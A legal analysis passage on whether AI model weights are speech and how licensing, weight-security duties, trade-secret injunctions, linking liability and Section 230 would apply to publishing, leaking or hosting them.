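Vagle's October 2026 proposal to include First Amendment protections in any licensing system for weights would apply in both situations. Much of the case for these safeguards is that a court might later decide that weights are speech. Without the safeguards, the whole system could then be struck down at once, as the encryption controls were before the *Bernstein* panel, and developers could publish everything while Congress wrote a new law. If Congress includes the safeguards and weights turn out not to be speech, it will have spent some money on lawyers and faster testing. The safeguards would also help developers plan releases around a known date and criteria.

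A serious objection is that courts may be too slow. An agency may learn that a developer plans to publish a dangerous model the same day, and no court can hear evidence on the model's capabilities by then. But *Freedman* allows a short restraint to preserve the status quo, so a statute could require every developer to give notice and wait while officials test the model.

The harder problem comes at the end of the waiting period. The Atlantic Council article suggests that emergency orders against hosted models should expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. If officials let such an order lapse by mistake, they can issue another and the company can switch the model off again. But if they miss a deadline for blocking a weight release, the developer can publish the weights, and no later order can recall them. A statute could let a judge extend the wait once if the agency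 showed that it had found signs of danger and needed a specific further test. Some risk would remain, and a legislature that can't accept it should give the agency more staff before it considers removing the deadline.

Officials may also object that they can't explain a refusal without revealing how to misuse the model. This is a valid concern about details such as the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard, which a judge can examine in private. But private review is less fair to a developer that can't see the evidence, and the Supreme Court decided *TikTok* without considering the classified material the government had submitted. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for hiding the criteria, because a rule against releasing a model that takes over five of 20 test computers doesn't reveal how to take over a computer.

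The broadest objection is that judges shouldn't second-guess the executive on national security. Judge Richey took roughly that view when he upheld the restriction on Philip Karn's encryption disk. But judges can still defer to the government when they review its decisions, and a judge who sees convincing test results will probably side with it. The safeguards matter most when the evidence is thin or officials have some other motive. In June the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic over a different matter, and some observers suspected that the government had singled the company out. A written finding, tested before a judge, would have helped to show whether that suspicion was right.

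## Duties to secure unreleased weights compared with bans on publishing them

A duty to guard unreleased weights against theft hinders hackers and disloyal employees, who have no right to give away the company's files. Unlike a ban or a licence requirement, it doesn't stop the developer from publishing anything. The duty should therefore remain valid even if a court holds that weights are speech, just as a city may require locks on a publisher's warehouse even though novels are speech.

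Trevino and Nikolich, who regard sharing weights as conduct rather than speech, point to security research that treats weights as valuable assets that could be stolen. The risk of theft is a good reason to require developers to secure unreleased weights, whether or not Trevino and Nikolich are right about speech. It gives little support to a publication ban, because a developer that publishes its own weights has not had them stolen.

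### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the framework must cover practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same clause but requires the developer to describe its practices "in detail".

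Neither law sets a level of security. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists "implementing cybersecurity practices" among the requirements, but a developer only has to follow the practices it has written down, so a company that promises little has few obligations. If a company promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, it has to keep that promise. In New York, breaking it could cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

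The words "unreleased" and "unauthorized" keep the clause from banning publication. Once a developer decides to post its weights, the transfer is authorized, and the developer only has to publish the usual deployment report.

A company could still restrict itself by accident. Its framework must also explain how it reviews risks before deployment, so if the company wrote there that it would never publish the weights of a model above some danger level, the state could enforce that commitment. But the company would have chosen the restriction, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

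New York's amended law also bars a large developer from deploying a model until it has filed a statement about its owners and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs. If weights are speech, a developer could object to this requirement as the publishers of trading advice did in *Taucher*. The state would answer that the filing concerns the company, not the model.

Companies are more likely to object under the First Amendment that the security clause compels speech, because it makes them write about their precautions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A description of who can copy a file is much less controversial, and SB 53 lets companies remove details that would help an attacker. A legislature could avoid this argument by requiring the precautions without requiring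 companies to publish a description of them.

Under both the California and New York laws, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft until someone has been hurt. California then allows 15 days for the report, and New York allows 72 hours.

New York's original bill required cybersecurity protections and also barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The amendments removed the second rule, which restricted publication.

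### Security rules that amount to publication bans

A statute that required developers to prevent anyone outside the company from obtaining an advanced model's weights would also bar developers from publishing them, even if its drafters were thinking only of hackers. If weights are speech, a court should treat the statute as a ban on publication. Similarly, a duty to keep weights secure until an official certifies the model would amount to requiring a licence to publish them.

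The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have required a developer, before training began, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, but only those "controlled by a developer". Because of that limit, a developer would not have had to be able to switch off a copy that a stranger had downloaded to a laptop.

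Without those four words, a developer could not have met the duty after an open-weight release. The only way to comply would have been never to publish the weights, even though the bill would not have explicitly banned publication.

SB 1047 would have covered some copies of weights outside the developer's control by regulating operators of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer was training or running models. This would have restricted how people used weights on rented machines, but not whether a developer could publish them.

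Other parts of the bill did restrict publication. The bill barred developers from making a model publicly available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. This rule had no exception for derivatives outside the developer's control. It would have applied to hosted models too, but would have restricted open releases more, because strangers can remove a published model's safeguards. A court that treated weights as speech could have upheld the shutdown duty as ordinary regulation and still required California to justify the release rule.

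SB 53 contains neither rule. Committee amendments to the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. The final requirements for frameworks and reports do not include this disclosure.

A security duty can also hinder publication if it is expensive to meet. SB 1047 required reasonable protections, including against "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. A stricter law might require the same expensive defences of every developer. If a small laboratory with $40 million to train a model then had to spend another $30 million guarding it, the laboratory might never finish the model it planned to give away.

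Courts usually tolerate side effects of this kind. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, without applying First Amendment scrutiny, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. But the Court made an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression. If weights are speech, a developer would argue that a law about securing weights does that. The state could reply that it chose weights because thieves want them. That reply is convincing if the law requires more spending where the danger is greater, but much less so if it requires the same defences for a model that its developer will publish next month.

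California and New York avoid the problem by requiring frameworks only from companies above their revenue threshold. But a start-up with a powerful model and little revenue therefore has no duty under either law to secure its weights.

### The trade-secret order against DeCSS

If weights are stolen despite security measures, the developer may want a court to stop them from spreading. Trade-secret law is an obvious basis for such a claim. In California, it protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A developer that had followed its own security framework would have good evidence of those efforts.

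The leading California case concerns DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program also at issue in *Corley*. Andrew Bunner posted DeCSS on his website so that Linux users could play DVDs and programmers could improve the program. The association that licensed the DVD encryption system sued him and many others in December 1999 and won a preliminary injunction against posting it.

In the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), Justice Janice Rogers Brown reviewed an injunction that barred Andrew Bunner from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. She assumed the trial judge was right that DeCSS disclosed secrets that were still secret, that its creator had obtained them improperly, and that Bunner knew or should have known this. She held that the First Amendment covered the program but, on those assumptions, did not bar the injunction. Brown considered the injunction content-neutral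 because the judge had issued it to protect the DVD Copy Control Association's property, regardless of the secrets' subject. She then asked whether it burdened "no more speech than necessary", a slightly stricter test than the one for statutes. The injunction passed because a secret has no value once everyone knows it and nobody could suggest another way to protect it. She also held that it was not a prior restraint, because it was content-neutral and responded to Bunner's earlier unlawful conduct.

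Brown called the decision "quite limited". Justice Carlos Moreno agreed only that the First Amendment does not always forbid such orders. He thought this order was a prior restraint because it barred Bunner from publishing a type of information anywhere. He also considered the association's claim "patently without merit".

Brown treated the government's purpose as controlling, a rule *Reed* has since qualified. Her conclusion probably still holds, because an order of this kind depends on how someone obtained the information, not on its subject.

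The association lost when the California Court of Appeal examined the facts in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004). The court noted that DeCSS had appeared online on 6 October 1999 and that by early November news sites were telling readers where to get it. The industry's lawyers sent 66 letters that month demanding its removal, and about 25 sites complied. When the association sued on 27 December, it counted at least 118 web pages that had displayed or linked to the program. Protesters then handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

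Nobody had established the date on which Bunner posted the program, so it might already have been public knowledge by then. The court reasoned that an order against disclosure can't protect a secret once it is public. It reversed the injunction as an unlawful prior restraint but stressed that a trial with more evidence might come out differently.

A developer whose weights were stolen would have a stronger claim than the association did in one respect. The association had little evidence of how DeCSS's creator had obtained the secrets, and California law allows people to work out a secret by taking a product apart. Nobody arrives at the same billions of weights independently, so an identical file is strong evidence of copying.

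The developer might also have more time to act. The Court of Appeal said that a brief or obscure posting does not necessarily destroy a secret, and a 140-gigabyte file spreads more slowly than a program short enough to print on a shirt. But the developer would still have to act within hours or days, whereas the DVD association waited almost twelve weeks.

### The broadcaster in *Bartnicki*

*Bartnicki v. Vopper*, decided two years before *Bunner*, is more favourable to someone who publishes what another person took. During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school, an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call in which a union president talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. The head of a taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and passed it to Frederick Vopper, who played it on his radio show. The two union officials on the call sued both men for damages.

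The Supreme Court ruled for Vopper by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Communications Privacy Law*, relied on three facts: the defendants had no part in the recording, they had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public matter. Stevens wrote that in those circumstances "a stranger's illegal conduct" does not remove First Amendment protection. He expressly left open whether the same would be true of trade secrets.

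Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, joined on narrower grounds. Breyer emphasised that the tape revealed a possible threat of violence, which the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping private. The majority needed their votes, so a court applying *Bartnicki* to weights would have to take this limit seriously. Publishing dangerous weights may create a threat to public safety rather than reveal one.

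### The thief, the first publisher and later reposters

Suppose an employee copies a frontier model's weights and sends them to a blogger, who posts them, and thousands of people then download and repost the file.

*Bartnicki* does not protect an employee who steals weights and publishes them, because Justice Stevens limited his ruling to people who had obtained the information lawfully. The government can punish the theft without deciding whether weights are speech. Publishing the weights does not end the employee's liability to the company either. In *Bunner*, the Court of Appeal accepted that the person who first took a secret might still owe damages after it became public.

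The blogger's position is less certain. A blogger who asked the employee to take the file helped with the theft and can't rely on *Bartnicki*. A blogger who received the weights without requesting them, like Vopper, had no part in the crime. But the wiretapping laws did not forbid receiving the tape, whereas California treats knowingly acquiring a stolen trade secret as a wrong in itself. Stevens did not say whether a state can defeat a publisher's defence by outlawing receipt.

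The blogger would also have to show that the weights concern a public matter. Brown held that the DVD secrets did not, because people could debate encryption and copying without them. If the blogger had found that the model secretly favoured one political party, that finding would plainly be a public matter, but the blogger could publish it with the model's answers and without the weights. Other researchers might need the weights to check the finding, but the blogger could let a few of them test the model without posting the file publicly. A court is therefore likely to uphold an order against the blogger if the developer gets to court while few people have copies.

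The later reposters have the strongest defence against a trade-secret order. In *Bunner*, the Court of Appeal refused to make everyone who repeats a widely published secret liable merely for knowing that someone had obtained it improperly. But someone who reposts the file an hour after the blogger may help destroy a secret that a court could still have protected. How widely the weights had spread at the time of each posting matters more than the order in which people posted them, so both sides would need records of dates and downloads.

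A criminal law against reposting stolen weights would raise a different issue, because the government would still have an interest in safety after the weights stopped being secret. If weights are speech, the government could not easily defend the law as a way to deter theft. Justice Stevens rejected a similar argument in *Bartnicki* for lack of evidence, and a ban on reposting would not deter a foreign spy who steals weights for private use. The government would have a better argument that each new copy makes the model available to more criminals, but it would need evidence that this is still true after thousands of downloads. If weights are not speech, *Bartnicki* would not apply, and a legislature could punish reposting no matter how many copies were already online.

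## Whether sites that host or link to weights can be held liable

Someone who reposts stolen or banned weights may be anonymous or abroad, but the website that stores the file or links to it often has a known owner in the United States. A developer or a government may therefore prefer to pursue the website. The DVD case is the main precedent on links. For sites that store what their users upload, Section 230, a 1996 statute, often matters more because it can end a claim before a court considers the First Amendment.

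### The order against linking to DeCSS

In January 2000 Judge Kaplan ordered Eric Corley to stop posting DeCSS until the trial. Corley removed the program but kept linking to other sites that carried it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience", and urged others to post copies. After the trial Kaplan barred the links as well.

A link tells a reader where something is and also takes the reader there. Kaplan considered the ban on linking to DeCSS content-neutral because it depended on what a click does, regardless of what information the link contains. He found it harder to decide whether the ban restricted too much speech. If it were illegal to link to any page that turned out to contain DeCSS, site owners would be afraid to link to pages they had not checked, and readers would lose an easy route to everything else on those pages.

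He therefore adapted a rule from libel law, under which public officials who sue a publisher must prove that it knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. Kaplan would bar a link only if the person responsible for it:

1. knows at the time that the forbidden material is on the linked site;
2. knows that it is circumvention technology that nobody may lawfully offer;
3. creates or keeps the link for the purpose of spreading that technology.

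The studios had to prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, and Kaplan found that they had. That standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, which is that a claim is more likely true than not.

Corley argued on appeal that Kaplan's test was too weak. He wanted the studios to prove that he intended to cause harm or help someone else cause it, and said a court could ban a link only if it could also ban a magazine from printing the address. The government had reservations about the test's high standard of proof. In *Universal v. Corley*, Judge Newman rejected both of Corley's arguments and upheld the order, but saw "no need" to decide whether the First Amendment requires a test as strict as Kaplan's. A later judge in New York could therefore use a less strict one.

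The appeal judges had asked the government whether a court could stop a newspaper from printing the addresses of bookshops that sold obscene books. Newman thought the comparison failed because a court can act against a bookshop before it has sold many copies, whereas a linked file can spread worldwide before anyone can stop it. The same reasoning applies to large models, since a 140-gigabyte file takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits per second and a court would rarely act that quickly.

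The trial judge in the California trade-secret case over DeCSS had already taken a different view of links from Kaplan's, barring posting the program but not linking to it. In a footnote to his opinion in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, Kaplan quotes that judge's view that website owners are not responsible for everything on the sites they link to.

### Kaplan's test applied to weights

Suppose Congress makes it illegal to offer the public the weights of a particular dangerous model, and a court uses Kaplan's test to decide who may link to them.

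A search engine company would normally not be liable. Its software lists pages that nobody at the company has read, so the company doesn't know that a result leads to the weights. If officials send the company the page's address and a copy of the law, it knows where the result leads and what the law says, but it still isn't trying to spread the model. If Congress wanted search engines to remove the result, it would need a test that doesn't require that intent.

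A newspaper that links to the weights in a story about their release probably knows both facts too, so the case would depend on its purpose in linking. A reporter has a good defence if the link is there as evidence that the leak is real, but not if the story tells readers to download the model before the authorities take it down. Corley had also published a news article, but his campaign to multiply copies of DeCSS was strong evidence that his links were meant to spread it. The test lets a judge punish one publisher and not another for the same link. That is uncomfortable for journalists, although the high standard of proof gives them some protection.

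A peer-to-peer index lists files that users hold on their own computers. It stores no weights, only a short identifier for each file. A user's software needs that identifier to find people who have pieces of the file. The operator of a page devoted to banned models would probably meet all three conditions. It would be harder to prove that the operator of a general index with millions of entries meant to spread a banned model.

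Peer-to-peer identifiers also weaken Newman's distinction between links and print. In BitTorrent's original format, the identifier is only 40 characters long, so a magazine could print it and a reader could type it into a program to start the download. An order that barred only clickable links would therefore achieve little, and extending it to printed identifiers would restrict something much closer to an ordinary published address.

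A model repository, a site where developers upload models for others to download, stores the weights itself. A court might therefore treat it as posting them, which Kaplan's order barred without applying the three conditions. But Corley chose to post DeCSS, whereas a repository may hold a million models that its staff have never examined. If weights are speech, the First Amendment would probably require some proof of what the repository knew. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that made it a crime to stock an obscene book, even unknowingly. The Court reasoned that under such a law booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. It did not decide how much a seller must know to be convicted.

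### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 bars courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It overrides state laws that conflict with it, including criminal laws. If a state banned the release of certain weights, it could prosecute the person who uploaded them, but usually not the website that hosts them.

Section 230's protection does not depend on the First Amendment, so a repository could claim it even if weights are not speech. A file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, though a state might argue that weights are a product instead. Even then, the state would still be blaming the repository for failing to remove a user's upload. In 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court used Section 230 to dismiss a suit against Armslist, a gun advertising site through which a man had bought the pistol he used to kill his wife and two other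 people. The court did so even though the plaintiff alleged that Armslist had designed its site to make illegal sales easy.

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. If Congress made it a crime to distribute the weights, prosecutors could charge a repository, though they would have to prove whatever knowledge or intent the statute required. A charge of only aiding the uploader would be difficult to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack, the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided the attackers just by knowing that the terrorist group used their services and failing to remove it. A repository that refused to remove a specific file and then promoted it would be easier to prosecute.

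This exception covers only criminal law, so if Congress wanted to enforce a ban on weights through civil fines, it should state in the new law that Section 230 does not protect hosts.

Copyright claims also fall outside Section 230, but a separate statute protects hosts that remove a file promptly after the copyright owner complains. The uploader can object, and the host can then restore the file unless the owner sues. It is unsettled whether a developer can use this process for weights, because US copyright law requires a human author. Copyright owners whose books or pictures a developer used in training might also complain, but they would have to show that the weights themselves infringe their copyright.

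A developer whose weights were stolen might find it harder to hold the hosting site liable than the thief. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal law, so in that circuit Section 230 would probably bar a claim against a host under California's trade-secret statute. The Third Circuit held in 2021 that the exception covers state law as well. The exception wouldn't cover a claim under the federal trade-secret statute, because Congress provided in 2016 that other federal laws should not treat that statute as an intellectual property law.

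A repository can also lose protection through its own actions. If it compresses a model to run on a laptop and publishes the new version, it is doing more than storing a user's file. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that it did not protect TikTok from a claim that its algorithm had recommended a deadly "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, while the Fourth Circuit took a broader view of the protection in 2025. A repository's list of trending models could raise the same issue.

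### New Jersey's pressure on service providers

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files. According to the company, he then urged its internet service providers to stop doing business with it. A provider has little reason to resist such a request, because complying loses it only one customer and refusing may lead to an expensive dispute with a state.

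The Supreme Court has since made it easier to challenge this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it unanimously allowed a claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping the gun-rights group. The Court applied the rule from *Bantam Books* that officials may persuade a company but not threaten it. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) describes a preliminary ruling from April 2026 in which a federal judge found that two former cabinet members had probably broken this rule by pressing Facebook to bar a discussion group and Apple to drop an app. Both the group and the app dealt with the public activities of immigration officers.

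Discussing immigration officers is plainly speech, but model weights may not be, so a developer who objected to pressure on a repository would have to show that weights are speech as well as prove a threat. Defense Distributed's own complaint about 2018 is part of the suit it has asked the Supreme Court to revive.

### California's suit over gun files on Odysee

On 6 February 2026, California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPEW and three men involved with them. Their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the defendants of distributing files for more than 150 guns and illegal accessories. A state analyst used a computer in California to download the files. Investigators then printed the frame of a Glock-style pistol in about seven and a half hours and assembled a working gun in another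 hour.

The defendants' two websites do not store the files. Visitors who click a download button are sent to Odysee, a video and file-sharing platform that California did not sue. California may have left Odysee out because of Section 230, since the state is relying on its own civil law.

California's case is a poor test of liability for linking to a stranger's file, because the state alleges that the defendants run the Odysee profiles and that Gatalog's leaders approve each file first. If so, the defendants plainly know what they are linking to and want people to download it. Kaplan's second condition, knowledge that the offer is illegal, would be harder to prove for at least one design, because its instructions told Californians that the gun was legal in their state, which California disputes.

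California's statutes protect people who link much less than Kaplan's test does. Since January 2026 the state has made it unlawful to "promote" or "facilitate" the illegal making of guns, even recklessly, and a court can impose up to $25,000 for each violation. CTRLPEW says the state reads these words to include making something easier. A similar law about weights could apply to a reporter whose link helped readers find a banned model, even if the reporter had no wish to spread it. CTRLPEW also says California presumes that certain website owners and managers have broken its law on distributing gun files unless they prove otherwise. Section 230 would probably stop the state from using that presumption against a platform that only stored other people's uploads.

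Five days after the California officials sued CTRLPEW, the company sued them in federal court in Florida, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). The judge in the Florida suit, *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, refused the company temporary relief, and it filed a new complaint on 1 May. In it, the company no longer challenges what California does within its own borders and asks the court only to protect publishing and reading in Florida. By then California had asked the San Francisco court for a preliminary injunction, and Alexander Holladay, who runs CTRLPEW, had stopped publishing new designs.

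CTRLPEW also says California told the court that it might have to enforce an order through internet providers and platforms. That could be difficult in California's own courts. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer who had won a defamation judgment against a former client wanted Yelp to delete the client's reviews. Three of the California Supreme Court's seven justices concluded that Section 230 barred an order requiring Yelp to do so. A fourth agreed that Yelp did not have to obey the order, mainly because the lawyer had never made Yelp a party to the case.

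If a platform took the files down, people in Florida would lose them too. CTRLPEW says it can't reliably block only Californians, because users can disguise their location. CTRLPEW may be overstating the problem, since Defense Distributed screens its visitors by state. But an AI model repository that received demands from several states might find it simpler to remove a model for everyone, and the strictest state would then decide what the whole country could download.

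### How repositories have handled removal

Repositories have sometimes restricted models when no law required it. In 2022 Hugging Face, a leading repository, blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board full of racist abuse. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people.

Developers have responded to leaks in different ways. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent copyright notices, and the code-sharing site GitHub took down a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. The program did not contain the weights, so GitHub had in effect removed a link, and no judge considered whether Kaplan's conditions were met. When a user posted a leaked Mistral model on Hugging Face in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed the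 leak but only suggested that the uploader credit the company.

A repository can also take a milder step and require users to identify themselves or accept conditions before they download a model. This would suit a law that let vetted researchers have the weights, though any of those researchers could share them.

### Too much removal or too little control

Civil liberties groups have good reason to fear that hosts would remove too much. A repository earns little or nothing from most of the free models it stores, so even a small risk of a large fine is a reason to delete one. In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days. Someone whose harmless model was deleted would have no First Amendment claim against a private repository.

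Weights make this problem worse because staff can't judge a model by looking at the file. A repository can automatically find exact copies of a banned file, but a simple comparison will miss a copy with even one weight changed. To be safe, the repository might delete every model built from the banned one, including versions adapted for translation or medical research.

The case for acting against hosts is that nobody else can do much once the weights are out. Kaplan defended the ban on posting DeCSS in much the same way. Large models are harder to host than DeCSS because of their size, so losing the main repositories would probably deter many casual users. It would hinder a determined criminal much less, because they could use a peer-to-peer network or a foreign site.

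Hosts are therefore a useful but limited point of control, which justifies a narrow duty better than a broad one. Congress could require a repository to block a particular file for a few days while a court decided whether it was illegal, and to remove it if the court found that it was. The uploader would have a chance to object, and the repository would not have to guess which models were dangerous. Kaplan's third condition would be a mistake in such a law, because a repository that had no wish to spread a banned model could leave it online. The condition is worth keeping for search engines and journalists, who don't hold the file and whose links often serve other purposes.
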